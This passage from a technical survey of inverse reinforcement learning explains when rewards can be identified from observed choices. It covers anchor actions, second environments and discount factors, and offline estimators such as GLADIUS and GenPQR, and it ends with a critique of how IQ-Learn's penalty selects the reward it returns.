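With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations for 2n unknown state values. The two policies are known, so if the equations determine the values, the inverse Bellman operator gives the reward. Adding a constant to the reward shifts the values in both settings, and the shifted values still satisfy the equations, so the equations can determine at most 2n − 1 independent quantities.

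In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test. They put the coefficients of the unknown values into a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. Cao and colleagues had already proved the underlying result, but their condition concerned all possible pairs of value functions and was hard to check. Both results assume that the observer knows the discount factors, the transitions and the softmax scale in each setting.

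The share of "move" in A shows how a change in patience separates the two accounts of the person in the two-state world.

| Discount factor | Staying has reward 0 | Only the state matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 92% |

If the reward depends only on the state, greater patience makes moving to B more attractive, because the person gives more weight to the time they will spend there. If staying has reward 0, greater patience makes the person more reluctant to use up the pleasant move, because making it again requires an unpleasant trip back.

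Rolland and colleagues show that when only the discount factor changes, the condition on the transitions is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward. When the transitions meet this condition, a second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the cost depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues also prove that two different discount factors always determine a quadratic cost up to a constant in their one-dimensional problem. If the two lane-keeping drivers described earlier ignored the future, the one who dislikes deviations and steering would, on average, not steer, because steering has a cost now and a benefit only later, while the one with a habit of correcting half the deviation would keep doing so.

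Changing the transitions can distinguish the costs just as well. With the ski lift, which returns the person to A after each move, the predictions are again 94% if staying has reward 0 and 50% if the reward depends only on the state.

A small change in the transitions can satisfy the rank condition but barely help to tell the costs apart. In the earlier example, when moves from A failed 10% of the time, the predicted shares under the three sets of costs differed by only one or two percentage points. The observer would need about 6,400 visits to A to reduce the standard error of an observed share to half a percentage point. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the solution is to small errors, as well as whether it is unique.

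Errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank misleading, because random errors tend to make dependent equations look independent. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues use the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the equations constrain different combinations of the unknowns. The second-smallest singular value must exceed the error in the transition matrices multiplied by √(2k) and by the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it must exceed about 2.8 times the error.

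#### Simulated tests

Cao and colleagues tested the idea in a random world with ten states and five actions. Given only the exact policy for γ = 0.95, their algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added the exact policy for γ = 0.25, the algorithm recovered the true reward from all six random starting points, up to a constant and small numerical errors.

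Rolland and colleagues checked the rank in 100 random worlds with 18 states and five actions. It was always 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1. They also used a 10-by-10 grid where an action sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. They could identify the reward by observing experts at two levels of this randomness, 20% and 40%, or by observing experts with different discount factors at the same level of randomness.

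Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the idealised choice model. Comparing two people with different levels of patience also requires assuming they have the same reward. Watching one person before and after a change in their environment seems safer, as long as the change doesn't alter what they want and the observer waits for them to adapt.

### Features of the world that people cannot influence

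A commuter can decide whether to carry an umbrella but not whether it rains. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes the weather, no number of environments will identify the full reward. We could add 100 to the reward for every action on sunny days, and the commuter would do nothing differently. The same applies to any variable whose changes depend only on its own previous value.

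This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting choices as long as the weather stays outside the commuter's control. For such cases, Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments also gives the right policy in a specified new environment. If so, watching someone in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

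They applied this test to a grid with 400 states, where wind pushed the agent one step in a random direction. The reward was never identifiable, but observing experts under four different wind distributions was enough to predict the best behaviour under any other wind distribution. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the state combined 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, which the firm couldn't influence. Observations at two levels of productivity risk gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but were enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a much higher level of risk.

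### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments may not need to wait for an informative change. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an experimenter who chooses the environments in which to watch a person and keeps only the rewards consistent with every observation so far. If the experimenter can create any transitions, they can narrow down the reward by binary search.

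An experiment of this kind could measure how much someone likes B, compared with a worse state A and a better state C. The experimenter sets the reward for A to 0 and for C to 1. The person chooses between staying in B forever and a gamble that puts them in C forever with probability p and in A forever otherwise. Someone who always takes the best option and prefers the gamble at p = 0.5 must value B at less than 0.5, so the experimenter tries p = 0.25 next. After ten choices, the experimenter knows the value to within about a thousandth.

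Cao and colleagues say the result identifies a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale. The scale remains unknown because someone who always takes the best option makes the same choices however strongly they prefer it.

In practice, an experimenter can rarely create every possible environment, so Amin and Singh also consider a limited set. Sometimes even observing a person in every environment in the set won't single out one reward. Because observing people is expensive, the aim is to choose the few environments that rule out the most rewards.

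Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), extend this approach to learning from a series of tasks. They point out that in a single environment, the ambiguity remains even if the person actively helps the machine understand their reward.

### Many people in one environment

Online services often observe thousands of people with different preferences in the same environment, rather than one person in several. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines such records by assuming that each person's action scores are a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. If one user never visits part of the service, other users' choices can help predict what that user would do there.

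Pooling helps with missing data but doesn't determine the unknown state values, since each person has their own reward and therefore their own state values. Tran and colleagues still have to assume that a specified weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state is known and the same for everyone. An anchor action is the special case where one action has all the weight.

They tested the method in simulations of driving, navigation and a recommender system, with 128 people and 500 decisions from each. For states that a person had not visited but others had, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78 respectively. A comparable method that analysed each person separately achieved 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. However, they first adjusted the true rewards to satisfy their assumption about the average, so the scores measure how well pooling fills in missing data.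 The scores would be just as high if the people's original rewards violated that assumption.

### Features, penalties and priors

Most practical methods return one reward even without an anchor or a second environment. Rolland and colleagues list several ways to select it, including matching features, maximising the margin between the expert's policy and others, and placing a prior on rewards. They note that none guarantees finding the true reward.

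#### Features

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features can identify it if the restriction is strong enough and correct. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its output, remaining capital and investment. This raised the rank to 803, which equals the number of unknowns (800 state values and three weights), so the weights were fully determined. The experiment recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The restriction also removed the unknown constant, because no combination of these features produces the same reward everywhere.

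Even a short list of features can leave the cost ambiguous if some combination of them has the same effect as potential shaping. Suppose the reward in the two-state world has one weight, w, for being in B and another, u, for the tedium of staying in A or moving in B. The score gap in A is then u + 0.5w, and the observer knows only that it equals 1.39. Tedium alone, a liking for B alone, or equal contributions from both would fit.

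#### Penalties

A penalty selects the smallest reward that fits, but which reward is smallest depends on how the observer measures size. In the two-state world, minimising the sum of the squared rewards gives 0.28 for moving in A, −0.83 for staying in A, 0.83 for staying in B and −0.28 for moving in B. Minimising the sum of their absolute values gives exactly 0 for moving in either state, −0.92 for staying in A and 0.92 for staying in B. The observer would have found these same rewards by choosing "move" as the anchor.

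The two penalties predict that someone who ignores the future would move from A with probabilities of 75% and 72%. We have no reason to think people's rewards have the smallest possible squares, and the original choices can't show which penalty is closer to the truth.

#### Priors

A Bayesian observer starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it using the choices, and so keeps several explanations instead of reporting just one. But all the rewards in the shaping family give the observed choices the same likelihood, so the data can't change their relative probabilities. If the observer initially thinks the account where staying has reward 0 is three times as likely as the account where only the state matters, they will still think so after a million choices with γ = 0.5.

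Observations with γ = 0 would change this quickly. Suppose the person then moves in five of ten visits to A. This result is about 1,900 times as likely if only the state matters as it is if staying has reward 0. An observer who initially favoured the reward-0 account by three to one would now favour the state-only account by more than 600 to one.

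## How is the cost estimated from logged data alone?

An anchor action determines the cost if the observer knows the choice probabilities and the transition probabilities. But the observer often has only a *log*, a fixed list of rows, each with a state, the action the person took there and the state that came next. The observer may be unable to run new trials, for example when the choices are a physician's treatment decisions.

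A classifier can estimate the choice probabilities from the log. The average value of the next state, E[V(s')], is harder to estimate, and it appears in both the anchor equation and the inverse Bellman operator. Rust could estimate it by counting transitions because his buses had only 90 mileage brackets. If the state also included each bus's route, its age and the weather, most states would appear in the log only once, and counting would wrongly give each one a single possible successor.

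### Why one next state is not enough

Without transition probabilities, the observer could try replacing the average E[V(s')] with the value of the one next state in the row. The *one-sample Bellman error* is then

r(s,a) + γV(s') − Q(s,a).

For the correct Q-function, this error averages to zero over the possible next states. It seems natural to square the errors and look for the Q-function with the smallest total, but this gives the wrong answer. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so, as Kang shows,

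average squared one-sample error = (true Bellman error)² + γ² Var[V(s')].

Suppose a person in state S has one action, which is worth nothing in itself and leads to state H or state T with equal probability. The person collects 4 in H and nothing in T, and then the process ends. With γ = 0.5, the correct values are V(H) = 4, V(T) = 0 and Q(S) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The one-sample error in S is 1 if the next state is H and −1 if it is T. These errors average to zero, but their squares average to 1, which is γ² = 0.25 times the variance of the next state's value, 4.

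The excess would do no harm if it were constant, but V(H) and V(T) come from the Q-function that the observer is fitting, so the fit can reduce the excess by moving the two values closer together.

| | V(H) | V(T) | Q(S) | Average squared error in S | Average squared error in H and T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Values with the lowest total | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

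The fit settles on 3.6 and 0.4 even with unlimited data. Researchers call this the *double-sampling problem*, because two independent next states from the same state and action would solve it. The observer could multiply the two errors instead of squaring one, and the product would average to the square of the true error. In the example, the four equally likely products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average to zero. But a log records only one next state for each decision, and in a large world the same state rarely comes up again.

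### GLADIUS

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) removes the excess with a second regression. Its method, GLADIUS, fits the Q-function and a second function, ζ(s,a) (zeta), that predicts the value of the next state. Both can be neural networks.

The quantity that Q should minimise has three parts:

1. **Choice likelihood.** Every row contributes −log π(a|s), where π is the softmax of Q. As in behaviour cloning, this determines the score gaps within each state.
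2. **Bellman error at the anchor.** Each row where the person took the anchor action a₀ contributes [r(s,a₀) + γV(s') − Q(s,a₀)]². The observer can compute this because the anchor's reward is known. It determines the level of each state.
3. **Correction.** From the same rows, the method subtracts γ²[V(s') − ζ(s,a₀)]².

If ζ equals the average value of the next state, the correction averages to γ² Var[V(s')], which equals the excess. In the coin-flip example, ζ(S) is 2. The correction is 1 for the correct values, so their total falls from 1 to 0. For the values 3.6 and 0.4, the correction is 0.64, which leaves a total of 0.16. The correct values now have the lower total.

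Training alternates between two updates. With Q held fixed, GLADIUS adjusts ζ to predict V(s') more accurately across all rows. With ζ held fixed, it adjusts Q to reduce the sum of the three parts. At the end, the reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

This is the inverse Bellman operator with ζ in place of E[V(s')]. It works for every action because ζ is fitted to all the rows, not only those with the anchor. If transitions are deterministic, there is no variance to remove, and the method needs only Q.

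The correction depends on ζ averaging over similar rows. If no state occurs twice and ζ is flexible enough to fit the value of every recorded next state exactly, its prediction errors are zero. The correction then subtracts nothing, and the bias returns.

Predicting the response to a known fee doesn't require transition probabilities either. Kang and colleagues point out that an analyst can write the new reward into each row of the log and run a standard reinforcement-learning method on the edited log. But if the effects of the actions change, the analyst needs a model of the new transitions.

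### A test on simulated bus engines

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's problem with 20 mileage levels and a discount factor of 0.95. Keeping an engine costs 1 per level of mileage, and replacing it costs 5. If the engine is kept, its mileage rises by one, two, three or four levels with equal probability. The log covers 100 decisions per bus, and the simulated manager follows the softmax model exactly.

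The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated reward. Rust's method and an offline version of Zeng and colleagues' maximum-likelihood method received the exact transition probabilities and the correct formula for the cost, while the others received neither. SAmQ groups similar states before applying backups.

| Buses | Rust | Maximum likelihood | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Behaviour cloning |
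|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 80.55 |
| 250 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 3.65 | 72.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | out of memory | 46.45 |

With 50 buses, the first three methods differ by much less than the standard errors, which range from 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. With 5,000 buses, GLADIUS clearly outperforms two methods that were given more information.

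This is partly because the test averages errors over the manager's own decisions, most of which happen at low mileage. In one run with 1,000 buses, 7,994 of the 11,324 decisions to keep an engine were at mileage 1. GLADIUS correctly estimated the cost there as 1.000, while Rust's method gave 1.012. At mileage 2, where the true cost is 2, GLADIUS was further off, giving 1.94 while Rust's method gave 2.02. Rust's method fits a single slope, so it has the same small percentage error at every mileage.

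Kang and colleagues also added variables to the state that were each drawn at random at every step and affected neither the cost nor the transitions. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two such variables to 6.1% with 20 and 11.4% with 100. The last case has about 10^130 possible states, too many for any method to list. The test shows that GLADIUS can largely ignore irrelevant variables, which is easier than learning a cost that depends on 100 variables.

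### What the convergence guarantee assumes

Alternating updates of two neural networks could easily get stuck. Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the true Q-function under several conditions, of which two are especially demanding:

- The chosen family of models contains the true Q-function.
- Small changes to the parameters can move the scores at the logged states in any combination, and the same holds for the predictions of ζ.

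The flexibility condition ensures that the gradient is zero only at the lowest possible loss, so there are no poor local minima even though the loss is not convex. More precisely, it ensures the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which means that half the squared length of the gradient is at least some positive constant times the gap between the current loss and the lowest one.

The error in Q then has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rows of data, so halving it takes four times as much data. The other shrinks at best in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of training steps, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many steps.

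Linear models with enough features satisfy the flexibility condition, and very wide neural networks satisfy it with high probability. A model needs at least as many parameters as there are different scores to adjust. In the test with 100 irrelevant variables, the 800 buses used for training produced about 80,000 different states and so about 160,000 scores, two per state. The network had two hidden layers of ten units each, which gave it far too few parameters to meet the condition. Its good result in that test is therefore evidence from simulation that the theorem doesn't explain.

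### Policy first, then Q, then the reward

An older approach avoids the double-sampling problem by never letting the fit change its own targets. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, estimate the policy, the Q-function and the reward in that order:

1. Train a model to predict the choice probabilities. Geng and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for this and kept only its policy.
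2. Estimate Q for the anchor action, using only the rows where the person took it. The softmax rule gives V(s') = Q(s',a₀) − log π(a₀|s'), so each row supplies a target, r(s,a₀) + γ[Q(s',a₀) − log π(a₀|s')]. Compute the targets from the current Q, fit a regression to them, and repeat. The choice probabilities then give the Q-values of the other actions.
3. Fit another regression that predicts V(s') from the state and action, multiply its prediction by γ and subtract the result from Q.

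Each round of step 2 is a Bellman backup in which a regression replaces the exact average. This is called *fitted Q-iteration*. In the coin-flip example, the first round gives 4 for H and 0 for T. In the next round, the targets for S are 2 after heads and 0 after tails, and the regression averages them to the correct value of 1. The regression can't reduce its error by changing V(H) and V(T), because those values are fixed during the round.

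Geng and colleagues applied the method to 11 American airlines deciding which of 1,770 routes between cities to enter. As the anchor, they set the reward for staying out of a route to zero. The five routes with the highest estimated reward for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. The model also predicted the airlines' decisions better than a method with a linear reward. Geng and colleagues then raised the number of non-stop competitors on each route from five to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, as expected, but American became more likely. They attribute this to factors missing from the data. Perhaps competitors gather on routes that are attractive for other reasons, and the estimated reward wrongly counts their presence as a benefit.

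### Using every row

Step 2 of Deep PQR discards every row without the anchor action. The later version of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces GenPQR, which uses them all. It starts from the simplest reward that fits the choices, log π(a|s), and finds the potential shaping that makes the anchor's reward correct. For an anchor with a reward of zero, it repeats the backup

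F(s,a) ← log π(a|s) + γ E[F(s',a₀)],

where a regression on all the rows supplies the average. F has the form of a Q-function, but it belongs to an imaginary person who receives log π(a|s) as a reward and always takes the anchor from the next step on. The estimated reward is F(s,a) − F(s,a₀).

In the two-state world with "stay" as the anchor, one backup starting from zero gives a reward of 1.39 for moving from A. The next two give 2.08 and 2.43, and the limit is 2.77, the figure found earlier from the anchor equation. The first estimate contains only the score gap between the two actions, and later backups add the difference in what follows each action.

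The anchor can also be a weighted average of several actions, as in the method of Tran and colleagues. If a hospital has separate records of how well patients do under usual care, the analyst could set the average reward of the physicians' usual choices to the average recorded outcome. This is appropriate only if the outcome measures what the physicians were trying to achieve.

The paper compares GenPQR with Deep PQR in a simulated world with five actions and gives both methods the same estimated policy. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

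| Recorded sequences | Rows with the anchor | Squared error, Deep PQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, Deep PQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Using every row helps most when the log contains few anchor actions. The transitions in this world were deterministic, though, so the comparison doesn't test how well either method averages over random next states.

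Fixing the targets has its own risk, because repeated regression can diverge even with unlimited data, as Kang and colleagues note. Suppose the model has one parameter, w, and gives one state the value w and another the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct answer is w = 0. If the log contains only steps from the first state to the second, each round sets the first state's value to γ × 2w. With γ = 0.9, w grows by 80% per round, and the log contains no steps from the second state that would bring its value back down. GLADIUS avoids this kind of divergence by minimising a single loss, but the optimisation problem is harder.

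### Loop-free recovery for continuous actions

The methods so far treat actions as a list, but a steering angle or a robot arm's movement can take any value in a range. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible actions through small corrections. These corrections estimate the gradient of log π(a|s), which gives the direction to change an action in to make it more probable.

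In the softmax model, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since V(s) doesn't depend on the action, Q has the same slope as log π. (This assumes a softmax scale of 1 and no built-in preference for some actions.) The method then has three stages:

1. Fit a Q-function whose slope matches the diffusion policy's, and which scores recorded actions above slightly altered ones. Fit V to this Q-function.
2. Choose a number b(s) to add to Q and V in each state.
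3. Compute Q(s,a) − γV(s') for each row and fit a reward to the results.

The slope does not determine a state's overall level, so b(s) is the usual unknown constant. Chen and colleagues choose it mainly by penalising the squares of the resulting rewards. They also require the value to be zero in states where the task has ended. Like any penalty on reward size, this selects only one of the costs that fit.

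Chen and colleagues compared the method with eight others on six simulated maze and robot tasks. Its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, against 0.69 for the next best method. It took 41 to 69% less time than the fastest alternative on each task, because it doesn't have to alternate between improving a reward and improving a policy. Results worsened with fewer demonstrations, and also without b(s).

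Two features limit its use with human records. Besides the demonstrations, it needs a second log collected by a reference policy, such as one that acts at random, and few hospitals or bus companies have such a log. Stage 2 also squares a quantity that contains a single next state, so when transitions are random it favours levels that make the possible next states look alike, as in the coin-flip example.

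### How quickly the error shrinks

The guarantee for GenPQR shows how errors in the early steps affect the reward. With errors measured as root-mean-square averages over the person's decisions,

error in reward ≤ (1 + √C) × [error in F + (1 + γ√D/(1 − γ)) × error in log π].

For an anchor action, C is one over the lowest probability with which the person takes it in any state. D is at least as large as C and also measures how well the logged states match those that someone who always took the anchor would visit. If γ = 0.9 and the person takes the anchor in at least 25% of visits to every state, the limit multiplies the error in log π by 57 or more. If the lowest probability is 1%, the multiplier is at least 1,001. These are worst cases, but they show how much less accurate the estimate can be when the person rarely takes the anchor.

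In the later version of the paper, rare actions of any kind also raise the limit on the error more than they did in the limit described earlier, because the policy's contribution now grows with one over the square of the smallest choice probability. More data reduces this contribution but doesn't remove the error that arises if the regression model can't represent the result of a backup.

The estimate can be good even when the limit is infinite. Someone who replaced the simulated bus engine at every opportunity would always be at mileage 1, so the higher mileages in the log make D infinite when replacement is the anchor. Estimation is still easy in this case, because the anchor equation gives the value of each mileage directly from the replacement probabilities.

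Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a different target, the reward with the smallest average square among all those that fit the policy. The average is weighted by how often the person visits each state and takes each action. They first estimate the policy by maximum likelihood and then compute this reward from it. Their analysis allows for dependence between one person's successive decisions. If the process takes τ steps to become roughly independent of its starting state, N decisions provide about as much information as N/τ independent ones.

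Suppose the state consists of d continuous variables and the true Q-function has smoothness β, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in the reward then shrinks in proportion to

N^(−β/(2β + d)).

With β = 2, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data if there is one state variable, and 128 times as much if there are ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better rate for all such functions, even if the observer already knows the shaping term. The faster 1/√N rate for GLADIUS doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that the analyst's chosen model contains the true Q-function.

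Computing the reward for this target doesn't amplify the policy error by 1/(1 − γ), whereas using an anchor can. This result assumes that the transitions are known exactly. When Belomestny and colleagues estimate them from the log, they approximate the values by a weighted sum of fixed functions, and their bound on the approximation error again includes the factor 1/(1 − γ). They also face the double-sampling problem again, which they handle by updating some averages quickly and the weights slowly.

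The error in these results is the estimate's distance from the selected reward, which may not be the person's own. In the two-state world, the selected rewards are −0.22 for moving in A, −1.33 for staying in A, 0.33 for staying in B and −0.78 for moving in B. If the person actually gets 0 for either action in A and 2.77 for either action in B, more data still brings the estimate closer to the selected rewards rather than the person's.

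### States and actions missing from the log

Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS identifies the reward only in states the person can reach. Suppose the two-state world has a third state, C, and no action in A or B leads there. The rewards in C then have no effect on the probability of any log that starts in A or B. If a new action led to C, the observer could not predict from the log whether the person would take it.

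If the person never took an action in some state, the log contains neither its choice frequency nor a record of where it leads. The inverse Bellman operator needs the latter. A neural network still outputs a reward for the action, based on states and actions that it represents as similar.

In the run with 1,000 simulated buses, the counts contain no decision to keep an engine at mileage 9 or 10. The true cost at mileage 10 is 10. GLADIUS estimated 9.36 and Rust's method 10.12. Rust's method came closer because it assumes that the cost rises linearly with mileage. If the cost of keeping an engine were twice as high from mileage 9 upwards, the manager would still almost always replace engines there, so the log would look nearly the same and both estimates would be far too low.

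The average errors reported for the simulation would not show this, because they give no weight to decisions that never occur. But a forecast may depend on those decisions. For example, if the price of a replacement engine doubled, the manager would run engines to higher mileages, and the forecast would depend on costs that the model had extrapolated.

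## Do methods that learn only a Q-function recover the cost or just the behaviour?

The estimators for logged data use an anchor action, or something similar, to set the level of each state's scores. A popular family of machine-learning methods works without this. These methods train a single Q-function, use its softmax as the policy, and compute the reward with the inverse Bellman operator. The best known is inverse soft-Q learning, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in *IQ-Learn* (2021). It imitated simulated robots very well from a single demonstration, and *IQ-Learn* reported that its rewards closely matched the true ones. But its objective is behaviour cloning plus a penalty on large rewards, and the penalty alone determines which of the many possible costs it returns.

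### From two nested problems to one objective

Garg and colleagues start from a max-min problem over rewards and policies:

max over r, min over π: E_D[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

E_D is an average over the demonstrator's steps, and E_π is an average over the steps of the policy π. In both, each step has γ times the weight of the step before it, and the weights sum to 1. H(π) is the entropy bonus, the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's steps, and ψ(r) is a penalty on the reward r.

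For a given reward, the minimisation finds the policy that earns the most reward, including the bonus. The maximisation then searches for a reward under which even this policy does little better than the demonstrator. Solving the problem directly requires either a nested loop, as in Rust's method, or training a policy and a reward against each other, which is often unstable. Garg and colleagues reduce it to a single search over Q in three steps.

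1. **Replace the reward.** For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function. We can therefore write r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] and search over Q, where V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].
2. **Simplify the policy's total.** With this substitution, the policy's average reward plus its entropy bonus is the average of V(s) − γV(s') over its steps. Each negative term cancels the positive term of the next step, as in potential shaping. Only (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] remains, where s₀ is the starting state.
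3. **Solve for the policy.** The policy now affects the objective only through V, and a higher V makes the objective smaller. The softmax of Q gives every state its highest possible V, which is log Σ exp Q(s,a), so the softmax solves the minimisation.

With a penalty on squared rewards, the problem becomes the maximisation of

J(Q) = E_D[r(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − E_D[r(s,a)²] / (4α),

where r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')] and V is the soft state value.

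The first term favours Q-functions that imply high rewards for what the demonstrator did. On its own, it would push the rewards up everywhere. The starting-value term prevents this by subtracting what the best policy could earn under the same rewards. The last term keeps the rewards small, and a larger α weakens this term.

J is concave in Q as long as every reward is below 2α, and Garg and colleagues show that the solution always lies in this region. J therefore has a single peak there, which gradient ascent can find when Q is stored as a table. If Q is a neural network, J may not be concave in the network's weights. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the sum in V becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy to approximate the softmax.

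### Behaviour cloning with a penalty

The cancellation in step 2 works for any policy's steps, including the demonstrator's. Kang uses this to rewrite the first two terms of J:

E_D[r(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] = E_D[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_D[log π(a|s)]

This is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices, with later choices given less weight. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn is therefore behaviour cloning. The Bellman equation contributes nothing because the state values in the two terms cancel.

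As in any fit to choices alone, adding a number c(s) to the score of every action in state s leaves this log-likelihood unchanged but adds potential shaping to the implied reward. Kang concludes that only the penalty selects one reward from the family that differ by such shaping, and that this selection reflects a preference built into the penalty and does not identify the true reward. Using an anchor action instead fixes c(s) through a claim about the person.

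Garg and colleagues prove that their problem has a unique solution, which is consistent with Kang's argument because the uniqueness comes from the penalty. The proof requires the penalty to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and squared rewards meet this condition.

The penalty squares Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], which is the Bellman error when the reward is always zero. IQ-Learn therefore fits the person's choices while keeping the Q-function as close as it can to one for zero reward. Garg and colleagues note that when the method uses only the demonstrator's record, its objective is the same as that of conservative Q-learning, a method for learning policies from logs, with all the logged rewards set to zero.

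#### How the penalty affects the fit

A strong penalty changes the predicted behaviour as well as the reward. Suppose the person moves on 80% of visits to state A and γ = 0, so the Q-values are the rewards. Maximising J gives these results for three penalty strengths.

| α | Predicted share of "move" | Reward for moving | Reward for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.19 | −0.77 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.26 | −1.06 |
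| Very large | 80% | 0.28 | −1.11 |

With α = 1, the penalty keeps the rewards small but makes the fit less accurate. As the penalty weakens, the predicted share approaches 80% and the gap between the rewards approaches the usual 1.39. Even when the penalty is too weak to affect the predicted behaviour, it determines the level of the rewards. Here it makes their average zero, with each action weighted by how often the person takes it.

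#### The same person, recorded from different starting points

The penalty weights each squared reward by how often the demonstrator takes the action, and discounting gives early steps more weight. The recovered cost can therefore depend on where the record begins. The table gives the result for the two-state world with γ = 0.5 and a penalty too weak to affect the fit. The last column shows what each set of rewards predicts if the person stops caring about the future.

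| Every record starts in | Moving in A | Staying in A | Staying in B | Moving in B | Share of "move" in A if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | −1.11 | 0.48 | −0.71 | 77% |
| B | −0.58 | −1.54 | 0.28 | −0.68 | 72% |

Both sets of rewards reproduce the 80% figures exactly. A person's tastes can't depend on where an observer began recording, so at least one set describes the person wrongly. If the person cares only about which state they are in, both sets are wrong, and the correct prediction in the last column is 50%.

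An implementation that samples steps evenly from one long record avoids this dependence. In the two-state world it would return the rewards that Belomestny and colleagues' criterion selects. That makes the answer more stable, but the choices don't support it any more than they support the other two.

When transitions are random, an implementation that squares Q(s,a) − γV(s') using the single next state in each row of data also has the double-sampling problem.

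### Imitation from one demonstration

IQ-Learn was a clear advance in copying behaviour in 2021. Garg and colleagues tested it on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using one demonstration from a trained program. The learner could also practise in the simulator, but without seeing the true reward. The table gives average scores for IQ-Learn and two earlier methods, GAIL and ValueDICE. GAIL trains a policy against a classifier, much as AIRL does, and ValueDICE learns a Q-function and a policy against each other.

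| Robot | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The difference is greatest for Humanoid, the robot with the most joints to control. Behaviour cloning scored only 2,057 on it even with ten demonstrations.

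Although its objective is cloning plus a penalty, IQ-Learn does much better than cloning when demonstrations are scarce. One demonstration covers few states, and a learner that makes a small mistake soon reaches a state the demonstrator never visited, where cloning has no data to guide it. IQ-Learn links its scores for different states through V(s'), and when it practises, it also trains on transitions from its own attempts. With unlimited data and a flexible model, it wouldn't have this advantage over cloning.

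Information about how states lead to one another is useful for imitation, even though it doesn't determine the cost. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a small world that has three states and lasts 100 steps. One action has a 50% chance of leading to a third state, which the demonstrator never reaches in the only recorded run. From there, one action leads back to a state the demonstrator did visit. Cloning learned the wrong behaviour in the third state and scored 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn scored 100. On a pole-balancing task with one demonstration and no practice, setting γ to 0 made training unstable, and the scores fell over time.

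### What the 0.99 correlation measured

Garg and colleagues also present IQ-Learn as a method for inferring rewards. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They also report correlations of 0.99 for pole balancing, 0.92 for a lunar lander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong.

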